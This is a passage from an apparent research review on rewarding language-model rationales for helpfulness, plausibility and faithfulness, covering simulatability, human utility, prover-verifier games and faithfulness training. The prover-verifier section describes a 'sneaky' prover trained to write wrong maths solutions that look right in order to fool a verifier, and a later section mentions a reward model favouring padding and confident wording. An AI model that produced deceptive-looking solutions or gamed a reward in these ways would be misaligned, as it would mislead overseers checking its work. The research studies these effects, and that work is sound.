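| Superb acting makes up for a slow plot. | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
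| The second half of the sentence outweighs the first. | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The penalty works as intended on the first rationale, but it also removes most of the second one's reward. Most readers would probably like the second rationale best. Good explanations often point to the answer, and Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself.

The explanations are text, so gradients can't pass through them directly. One version of the game uses straight-through gradients and the logarithms of the two probabilities. The other uses REINFORCE with the reward above. Hase and colleagues tried both versions on a model that explains without reference to its answer and on one that explains the answer it has chosen. The table gives LAS scores.

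| Explanations | Dataset | No game | Gradient version | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written without the model's answer | SNLI | −15.8 | −10.1 | −10.8 |
| Written without the model's answer | CommonsenseQA | −7.1 | −6.3 | −5.0 |
| Written for the model's answer | SNLI | 4.3 | 3.0 | −0.6 |
| Written for the model's answer | CommonsenseQA | −1.3 | 3.1 | −9.2 |

The gradient version reduced leakage, from 85.58 to 75.21 per cent in the last row's setting. But only one of its four changes in LAS, the one in the first row, was statistically significant, and the explanations in that row still made the simulator less accurate on balance. Training with REINFORCE was unstable.

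A different system design achieved more than the game. One model writes an explanation for every possible answer, and a second model is given those explanations and chooses an answer. Without any reward for simulatability, this system scored 6.7 on SNLI and 10.3 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 4.3 and 14.7 for human explanations.

Helping the simulator is also only loosely related to helping a person. Three of the researchers did the simulator's task themselves on 600 examples. In 159 of these, the explanation had corrected the model simulator's prediction. It did the same for the person in only 50 of those cases and made no difference in 104, often because the person could already predict the answer from the input.

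Crowdworkers rated explanations from 1 to 5, and their ratings had no clear relation to whether an explanation had helped the simulator. The best predictor of a rating was whether the explanation leaked the model's answer. Leaking explanations averaged 2.58 on CommonsenseQA and 3.21 on SNLI, compared with 2.44 and 3.02 for the others. These differences are small, but training on such ratings would slightly reward the model for leaking its answer.

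### Helping people to the correct answer

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, measure *human utility*, which is whether a rationale lets people solve a problem they would otherwise get wrong. Five crowdworkers answer a question, read a model's rationale and answer again. The majority answers before and after decide the category:

| Before reading | After reading | Category |
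|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Useful |
| Right | Right | Unsure |
| Wrong | Wrong | Not useful |
| Right | Wrong | Not useful |

"Unsure" covers questions that people could already answer, where the rationale could not be shown to help. "Not useful" includes both rationales that failed to help and rationales that did harm.

Across three models, 17.8 per cent of rationales were useful on StrategyQA and 15.3 per cent on OpenBookQA. The next table gives the results for StrategyQA. Its last row shows the same T5-Large model after further training with a reward for usefulness.

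| Model | Its own accuracy | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60.0% | 20.3% | 25.8% | 53.9% |
| T5-3B | 56.7% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 46.7% |
| T5-Large | 67.0% | 15.1% | 44.1% | 40.8% |
| T5-Large, trained for usefulness | 65.1% | 17.0% | 40.2% | 42.8% |

The most accurate model wrote the least useful rationales, so a developer can't choose a model for its accuracy and expect its explanations to help. The shares of useful rationales are low partly because people could answer about half of the StrategyQA questions without a rationale, and under the definition no rationale for those questions could count as useful.

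A rationale can be useful even if it is false. In one example, the question was whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, and the correct answer is yes. The rationale dated the movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early. Capone was born after that, so the rationale still led people to the right answer and counted as useful.

To reward usefulness in training, Joshi and colleagues needed an automatic substitute for people. They noticed that useful rationales also helped people answer related questions, while unhelpful ones often made people worse at answering them. GPT-3 wrote the related questions, and people checked them. Some rephrase the original, some reverse its answer, and some need similar reasoning. For example, "Can the Moscow Kremlin fit inside Disney Land?" (yes) becomes "Is the Moscow Kremlin bigger than Disney Land?" (no).

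Their reward, *GEN-U*, puts two small language models in the reader's place. One answers the related questions without the rationale, and the other answers them with it. Each question gets a score:

- 1 if the answer is right with the rationale and wrong without it
- 0 if both answers are right
- −1 if the answer is wrong with the rationale

GEN-U is the most common score, so results of 1, 1, 0, 1 and −1 on five related questions give a GEN-U of 1. Reversed questions offer some protection against leaks, because a rationale containing only "yes" would lead a reader to the wrong answer about which site is bigger, although it would still help with a rephrased question.

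GEN-U has a correlation of 0.227 with human utility, compared with 0.035 for the model's accuracy. Both figures are Theil's U, the share of uncertainty about one quantity that knowing the other removes. Knowing GEN-U therefore removes less than a quarter of the uncertainty about whether a rationale is useful, which Joshi and colleagues acknowledge is low for a reward.

They used it to train T5-Large with Quark. Useful rationales rose from 15.06 to 17.01 per cent and unhelpful ones fell from 44.10 to 40.20 per cent. On a test set of about 460 questions, that is roughly nine more useful rationales and 18 fewer unhelpful ones. The model also answered about nine fewer questions correctly. Changes this small could be chance, but the changes in usefulness are in the right direction, and it counts in the study's favour that it measured them with people rather than with the reward.

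### Writing for a sceptical checker

A model can learn what fools a fixed reader, just as it can with a fixed judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) deal with this by training the reader against deliberate attempts to deceive it. They want *legible* solutions, which a reader can easily check for correctness.

In their game, a large model called the *prover* solves school maths problems. It is prompted either to be helpful or to be "sneaky", which means writing a wrong solution that looks right. A much smaller model, the *verifier*, reads the solution without access to the correct answer and scores how likely it is to be right. Each round of training starts by teaching the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the current and earlier provers. PPO then trains the prover against that verifier.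 In the next round, a new verifier trains on examples that include the misleading solutions the prover has just learned to write.

The prover's reward depends on how the verifier's score compares with the average for solutions to the same problem in the same role. For a solution that scores 0.6 above average, the rewards are:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward, helpful role | Reward, sneaky role |
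|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.6 above average | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Wrong | 0.6 above average | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Right or wrong | Below average | −1 | −1 |

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. The helpful and sneaky provers soon wrote in different styles that a tiny classifier could tell apart. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of looking for mistakes. This is also a form of leakage, because the wording reveals whether the solution is correct.

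With the better reward, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool each new verifier. The game worked when the verifier's initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training in the game became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

In the main test, 75 contractors judged whether solutions were right, with 45 seconds for each, and gave 15,983 judgements. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became hard to follow, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. With each round of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged them about as well as the starting model's solutions, and the prover solved far more problems than the starting model had.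 The game therefore mostly preserved legibility while the model improved, with a model rather than a person as the reader in training. This is better evidence for using a model reader than LAS or GEN-U provides.

The evidence on deception is weaker. People seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes over the rounds, as we would expect from the verifier's difficulties. But this result comes from a pilot study of ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

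Reinforcement learning made people's judgement worse in the study by Wen and colleagues but better in the maths game, probably because the correct answer to every training problem was available in the game. The prover in its helpful role lost reward for convincing the verifier of something false, and the verifier kept learning from new deceptions. The method is much harder to apply to questions without a known answer, where people most need good rationales.

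### Separating the solution from the explanation

Training for legibility reduced accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60 per cent in the game and 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct. They try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A *solver* learns only to get the right answer. A *translator* then rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, and loses reward if it changes the final answer.

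On school maths problems, the solver was 57.0 per cent accurate and the translator's versions were 56.9 per cent accurate. The ordinary game, with the same kind of model, reached 22.3 per cent. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the prover in the ordinary game had no space to work out the problem before writing its proof, as Kim and Lee point out. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

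They call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, as 99.8 per cent of translations did. This is much weaker than faithfulness in the usual sense, because the translator can replace every step of the solver's reasoning with a different argument for the same answer. Such a translation may be fine for checking whether the answer is right, but the reader learns nothing from it about how the solver found the answer.

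Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, go a step further and give the explaining model the correct solution from the start. Their "teacher" reads a maths or programming problem with its solution and writes an explanation connecting the two. A "student" model then reads the problem and the explanation, and the teacher's reward depends on how probable the solution has become to the student. Leaving out two small terms for the worst individual tokens, the reward is:

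> reward = student's average log probability of the solution's tokens − 3 × average KL divergence between teacher and student over the explanation's tokens

The first term alone would reward the teacher for copying out the solution. The second penalizes the divergence, at each point in the explanation, between the next-token predictions of the teacher, which is given the solution, and the student, which is given the problem but not the solution. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9. If the token is a natural next step, the student might give it 0.6, and the divergence is about 0.2 when all other tokens count as one option. If it reveals the solution before any step has led there, the student might give it 0.001, and the divergence is about 5.9. The teacher therefore scores better when each step follows from what the student already has. This handles leakage more precisely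 than the penalty in LAS training, because an explanation may reach the solution as long as the student could follow each step.

Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher with 7 billion parameters and used its explanations to train new students. A student of the same size averaged 49.5 per cent on three tests of maths and science after learning from the teacher's explanations, 46.6 per cent after learning from those of DeepSeek-R1, a model about a hundred times larger, and 39.2 per cent with neither. The advantage over DeepSeek-R1 is modest, and on one of the three tests it is a single problem out of 30. But the reward did predict which explanations students would learn most from. When the researchers sorted explanations into 16 sets by reward and trained a student on each, the correlation between a set's rank and its student's results was above 0.89. The teacher's explanations also helped a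 student with 32 billion parameters, so they weren't just tuned to the model that had supplied the reward.

This is a much clearer success than the earlier attempts to reward rationales for helping a reader. However, all the readers were models, and a poor balance between the two terms produced repetitive or overlong explanations, much as MaRio's factuality reward did.

### Whether accurate models explain more helpfully

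Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and developers mostly train them on whether the final answer is right. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether this reasoning helps weaker models. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They cut each chain off at many points and had a weaker model finish the problem from there. *Transfer utility* is the weaker model's average accuracy over all the cut-off points.

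Cutting the text off guards against reasoning that is useful only because it ends with the answer. A chain of thought may still mention the answer early, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only truncated chains that did not contain the answer. The models ranked similarly, with an average correlation of 0.84.

The reported correlation between a model's accuracy and its transfer utility is −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81 per cent, but came 11th out of 12 for transfer utility. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate and came first, and DeepSeek-R1 came third. The correlation calculated from the 12 models' overall rankings is only about −0.17, which is too weak to establish a trade-off. A safer conclusion is that training for correct answers doesn't reliably produce reasoning that others can use.

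Roytburg and colleagues scored the chains of thought with three ordinary reward models, including one that rates each step, and found almost no correlation between the scores and transfer utility (about −0.09 to 0.02). A developer who wants reasoning that helps weaker readers would therefore have to reward that help directly.

Transfer utility seems to matter for supervision, at least in maths. When a weak model checked maths solutions for errors, its warnings were more often correct for models with higher transfer utility (rank correlation 0.90 for solutions with planted errors). On the science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. A checker can redo a line of arithmetic but can't tell from the text whether a claim about chemistry is true. The study included no human readers.

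### Whose reason helped?

A rationale can lead its reader to the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave several models the same chain of thought for medical calculations, after another model had removed any stated answers. Agreement between the models rose from 25 per cent to as much as 66 per cent, though they sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 43 to 24 per cent when it was given a weak model's reasoning. A reward for simulatability would treat much of this as success, because the readers reach the same answer as the writer.

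People may respond to the same quality. Pal and colleagues asked 15 researchers in computing and healthcare to rate chains of thought from four sources, and the ratings followed agreement between models more closely than accuracy. Four sources are too few to confirm this, but the finding fits the results on persuasive explanations, which made readers more likely to agree with an answer whether or not it was right.

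A rationale can also help the reader predict the model without giving the model's own reason. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had GPT-5-mini predict how a smaller model would answer a second question about a passage. Reading the chain of thought that Llama-3-8B had written for the first question raised the share of exact predictions by 24.0 percentage points. But the same text raised it by an average of 18.2 points when GPT-5-mini predicted other models' answers. Most of the help must have come from information about the passage that any competent model would use.

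A developer who wants the model's own reason could subtract this shared part and reward a rationale only for improving predictions of the model that wrote it more than predictions of other models. In the example, that would leave 5.8 of the 24.0 points. A signal this small would be hard to distinguish from the noise of policy-gradient training, and the reward would give no credit for a reason that several models actually share.

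## Does training for plausibility make rationales less faithful?

Training for plausibility can make rationales less faithful. A plausibility loss scores only the rationale, so training can lower the loss by changing the reason the model gives without changing how the model reaches its answer. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some would drop plausibility as a training target. Others train for plausibility and faithfulness together, or train only for faithfulness and then ask people whether the rationales are still plausible.

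### Lowering the loss without changing the answer

Model B from the deletion example depends mainly on the reviewer following a complaint with "but". Suppose its extractor at first picks {drags, but}, which accurately reflects this, and deleting those words lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.35 (the numbers are again invented). Training on the gold rationale then teaches the extractor to pick {acting, superb} instead.

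| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | {drags, but} | {acting, superb} |
| Token F1 against the gold rationale | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of "positive", full review | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.55 | 0.03 |

If the extractor and the task model are separate, the plausibility loss has zero gradient with respect to every task model parameter, so training on it changes only the model's stated reason. With a shared encoder, the loss can change the task model too, but the loss is just as low if the model doesn't use the marked words to answer. On full film reviews, the task model hardly relied on the words chosen by UNIREX's plausibility-only extractor.

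Training written explanations to imitate gold rationales or to score well with a judge also doesn't specify how the model should work out its answer. Such training makes rationales less faithful only if they were fairly faithful to begin with, and it does no harm if the model's real reasons are the ones people would give.

### Why some researchers reject plausibility as a target

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg note that people explain things for purposes such as teaching, checking someone's understanding, assigning blame and persuading. They argue that persuasion serves the person giving the explanation, whereas someone using a model wants to understand its decision and doesn't need to be persuaded of it, even when it is right. They therefore call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, and think users should learn how the model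 decided and then judge for themselves whether that makes sense.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) opposes plausibility as a target in explainable AI (XAI), even for explanations that are reasonably faithful. According to a review it cites, plausibility was the most common criterion in 181 papers that quantitatively tested a new explanation method, with 68 using it. The paper's main objection is that convincing explanations increase trust in individual answers, including wrong ones. It cites an experiment in which misleading explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

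An invented example shows why this can make a person and a model perform worse as a team. The model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A reader accepts the answers that have convincing rationales and works out the rest alone, with 70 per cent accuracy.

| | Before training for plausibility | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a convincing rationale | 72 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong answers with a convincing rationale | 6 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
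| Questions the reader works out alone | 22 | 0 |
| Correct answers in the end | about 87 | 80 |

Before training, the reader and model together do better than either alone, because most of the wrong answers come with unconvincing rationales that give the reader reason to doubt them. Training removes this clue, which real rationales can also provide. In the ZARA study, the model's answer was more often wrong when people found its rationale implausible. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training for approval made people accept more wrong answers.

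*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* does allow plausibility a role as an intermediate step. Developers could train for a closer link between how plausible an explanation is and whether the answer is right. That would help the reader in the example, but it would not make the explanations faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

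### Whether plausible explanations help people predict the model

If plausible explanations were usually faithful too, these objections would matter less in practice. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested one aspect of this, *counterfactual simulatability*, which is whether an explanation tells people how the model will answer related questions. For example, a model that says eagles can fly because "all birds can fly" should also say that penguins can fly. If it does, the explanation describes the model accurately, even though the explanation is false.

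In the test, a model answers a question and explains its answer. Language models then write ten related questions. Annotators decide what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each one, and the researchers put the same questions to the model:

> precision = related questions on which the model gives the implied answer ÷ related questions for which the explanation implies an answer

Leakage-adjusted simulatability has to correct for rationales that state the model's answer. This is less of a problem here, because people predict the model's answers to questions other than the one the rationale explains.

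GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it answered no. The explanation was coherent and contained relevant facts, but it led readers to expect GPT-4 to answer yes.

Precision on StrategyQA's yes/no questions was as follows:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
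| Explanation written before the answer | 77.3% | 81.1% |
| Explanation written after the answer | 76.8% | 83.9% |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the explanations were informative, but people who relied on them would have been wrong about one time in five. The test can detect bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent.

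People also rated how plausible the explanations were, based on factual correctness and logical coherence. Across four explanations of the same question, plausibility and precision correlated at only 0.012, or 0.021 using ranks. Different annotators' plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388 and 0.376. Noise probably lowers the measured correlation between plausibility and precision, since each precision score is based on only about six usable questions. But even if noise had cut the true correlation to a third of its size, the true correlation would be no more than about 0.06.

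This is good evidence that a developer can't assume more plausible explanations will be more informative about the model. It doesn't show that training for plausibility makes them less informative, because the study compared existing explanations and didn't train any models. All four explanations came from two fluent models, so they may not have differed much in plausibility.

The related questions could supply a training reward. GPT-4 agreed with people about the implied answers almost as well as people agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.486, compared with 0.504), so Chen and colleagues suggest replacing the annotators with a language model. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier test that doesn't need a reader. A language model edits the input according to the explanation's logic, and the task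 model labels the result. If the explanation is that a dog is an animal, "The dog is barking at the girl" becomes "The animal is barking at the girl", and the label should still be the one the logic implies. The edits have to make sense, though, and simple substitution can turn "the boy is outside" into "the boy is a tire swing".

### The case for training both

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that explanations must be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful. *Unifying VXAI* also includes plausibility among the properties an explanation should have, partly because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), users found technically correct explanations unintelligible and asked for concrete examples connected to care work. But an expert in the same study warned that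 a false explanation could do more harm in critical medical uses.

An explanation can be easy to understand without being plausible, however. "The model relied on the word 'but'" is easy to understand, even though most people would consider it a poor reason for calling a review positive. Training for clear language and familiar concepts would make explanations easier to understand without pushing the model towards the reasons people expect.

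*From Plausible to Actionable* proposes that people treat a language model's explanation as an argument to evaluate rather than a report of how the model decided. For example, a doctor could get the evidence for and against several diagnoses before deciding. This works best if the reader can check the argument independently. In a fact-checking study in Sun's thesis, 64 per cent of participants opened both available evidence passages for every claim. But participants who said they relied more on the AI system used its explanations more, while those who relied on it less used the evidence more. The people most exposed to a misleading explanation may therefore be the least likely to check it.

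In UNIREX, Chan and colleagues train for plausibility and faithfulness together. Adding the faithfulness losses raised comprehensiveness while barely reducing plausibility, so the two properties don't have to conflict.

An explanation is accurate if the trained model depends on the highlighted words, even if these losses made the model fit the explanation. The method's weakness is in how developers check for that dependence. UNIREX checks by deleting words, and *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that such tests are unreliable for large language models. The models' answers can vary between runs, and removing a comma can change them. A model may also refuse an unnatural input, or keep predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses one has been deleted.

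### Making the answer depend on the selected words

Developers can design the system to rule out the simplest kind of unfaithfulness. If the predictor receives only the words selected as the rationale, a plausibility loss can no longer change the rationale without affecting the prediction. However, the predictor then loses any useful information in the rest of the text.

Jacovi and Goldberg compiled results for three such methods on eight or nine datasets each. The table shows the percentage increase in each method's errors over a comparable model that read the full text, so 100 per cent means twice as many errors. FRESH, the method from *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, trains the selector and the predictor separately.

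| Method | Smallest increase | Median | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* | 7% | 31% | 160% |
| HardKuma | 0% | 13% | 199% |
| FRESH | 0% | 16% | 90% |

The methods use different underlying models, so we can't use the table to rank them. The loss of accuracy varies widely between tasks. HardKuma made three times as many errors as the full-text model when sorting news articles by topic, but no more than that model on one version of the film-review sentences.

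Even this design doesn't guarantee faithfulness, as the example of the film about Iran showed. Besides the position of the selected words, the selector could pass on a label through other signals that readers wouldn't notice. Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict the 2016 system's decisions on IMDB reviews from the number of selected words, capital letters and punctuation marks such as commas. They succeeded 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 51.2 per cent when they used the same counts from the full reviews.

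They propose a different order, *predict-select-verify*. The model first answers from the full text, so it loses no accuracy. A selector then looks for words that support this answer, and the system checks that the model gives the same answer from those words alone. Readers can treat these words as evidence for a decision the model has already made.

This accurately describes what the highlight means, but the guarantee is modest. Suppose that "disappointed" alone is also enough to make the model call the Iran review negative. The word would pass the check, even though changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed the original prediction. To find such prejudices, a developer still needs to test what happens when other words change.

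### Training for faithfulness and checking plausibility

Some methods take their training signal from the model's behaviour instead of from readers' opinions. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, started with a model that answers questions and selects supporting sentences, trained on gold rationales. They then added a faithfulness reward:

> reward = answers unchanged when the model reads only the selected sentences − answers unchanged when it reads only the other sentences − penalty for selecting too much or too little

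The model makes both sets of predictions itself. REINFORCE handles the discrete choice of sentences. The table shows results before and after adding the reward.

| | FEVER | MultiRC | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer from the selected sentences | 85.1 → 97.4% | 81.7 → 82.3% | 94.8 → 96.6% |
| Same answer from the other sentences | 85.1 → 83.6% | 69.2 → 67.0% | 92.2 → 91.3% |
| F1 against gold rationales | 93.9 → 93.3 | 78.3 → 78.6 | 73.8 → 74.9 |

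The reward hardly affected agreement with people, so there was no general trade-off. But the second row limits what we can conclude about faithfulness, because the selected sentences often weren't necessary for the answer, though they were usually enough. On FEVER, the model gave the same answer 83.6 per cent of the time without them. Some documents contain several sentences that would justify the answer. The model's labels also had an F1 of 75.6 from the claim alone, compared with 89.3 with the claim and the full document.

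Atanasova and colleagues also rewarded the model for giving similar explanations when random words were missing. This slightly improved agreement with gold rationales on all three datasets, apparently by removing irrelevant sentences. Their third objective, which made explanations reflect the model's confidence, helped only on film reviews.

The gold rationales were essential for plausibility. Without them, F1 fell to 56.1 on FEVER, 34.8 on MultiRC and 50.0 on film reviews. Adding the faithfulness reward raised the film-review score to 64.6 but lowered the other two, to 51.6 and 24.4. The researchers partly blame their architecture, which mixes information from all the sentences and so makes it hard to learn which ones matter. Still, a developer who trains only for faithfulness may find that the rationales fail the plausibility check.

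Implausibility isn't always a fault in an explanation. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) warns against using plausibility as the only measure, and considers implausible explanations the really useful ones. *RewardExplainer* tests explanations by editing responses and checking how the reward changes. Suppose an explanation names a friendlier tone as the reason one response got a higher reward than another. A language model adds that tone to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower reward rises and the higher one falls. DPO trains the explainer to prefer explanations that pass over ones that don't.

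Across nine combinations of reward model and explainer, this raised the pass rate by 5 to 16 percentage points. In the best case, the rate rose from 32.3 to 48.4 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent for explanations from GPT-4o. If the rewrites moved the reward up or down at random, about a quarter of explanations would pass. In every combination, more than half of the explanations still failed.

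The explanations also revealed reasons that few people would find acceptable. One reward model seemed to favour padding, polished language and confident wording that added no substance. The researchers then built training examples in which the worse response had these features. Retraining on them raised that reward model's score on a test of resistance to reward hacking from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent, while the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2. A method that favoured reasons people find acceptable might have missed the problem. A language model rated the quality of the explanations, so the study doesn't show how people would judge them.

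G-TEx, a method in Sun's thesis, finds the words that influenced a model's answer, feeds them back into the model as a graph, and trains it to write explanations. To test faithfulness, the researchers insert a word into the input. If the word changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. G-TEx's explanations did better on this test than those from ordinary fine-tuning, and people rated them slightly higher. The gains varied between tasks. G-TEx also learns from human-written explanations, which probably helps keep its output plausible.

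Another method, CLUE, explains why a fact-checking model is uncertain by finding phrases in the claim and the evidence that agree or conflict, then having the model write about them. One version puts these phrases in the prompt, and the other steers the model's attention towards them. Both were more faithful to the model's uncertainty than ordinary prompting, and people generally preferred them. But the steered version was more faithful, while people found the prompted version more helpful. Sun suggests that the steered version sticks too closely to fragments of text and leaves out context that readers want. Two methods can therefore both improve faithfulness and plausibility, and a developer choosing between them may still have to trade one for the other.

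### Reasoning written before the answer

A model's answer can depend on reasoning it writes first, but it doesn't have to. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, writing the explanation before the answer made no clear difference to precision. Rewarding reasoning for how plausible it looks can make it less faithful to what the model does, just as a loss on highlighted words can make those highlights less faithful.

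Measuring that separation is difficult because different tests measure different kinds of dependence. Some change the input or the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes as expected. Others try to remove the knowledge stated in a reasoning step from the model's parameters and check whether the answer stays the same. Both approaches have known problems. For example, a model may omit an influential hint simply because its reasoning is too short to include everything, and removing irrelevant knowledge can also change the answer.

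In FaithMATE, Sun and colleagues tested whether training a model to improve on one of these measures also improves it on the others. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, used one measure to pick the most and least faithful, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. They then scored the trained model with that measure and others. The experiments covered six measures, three medium-sized language models and two question-answering datasets.

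Improvements on one test that changes the input or reasoning usually didn't carry over to other tests of that kind. Training on the test that removes knowledge from the model's parameters gave more consistent gains across both kinds of test. A developer who trains on a single measure may therefore improve only what that measure detects.

The researchers also read the chains of thought. Training on tests that change the input or reasoning usually made the reasoning fit the answer better. Training on the parameter test produced more consistent measured gains but smaller visible changes, so readers might not notice the improvement.
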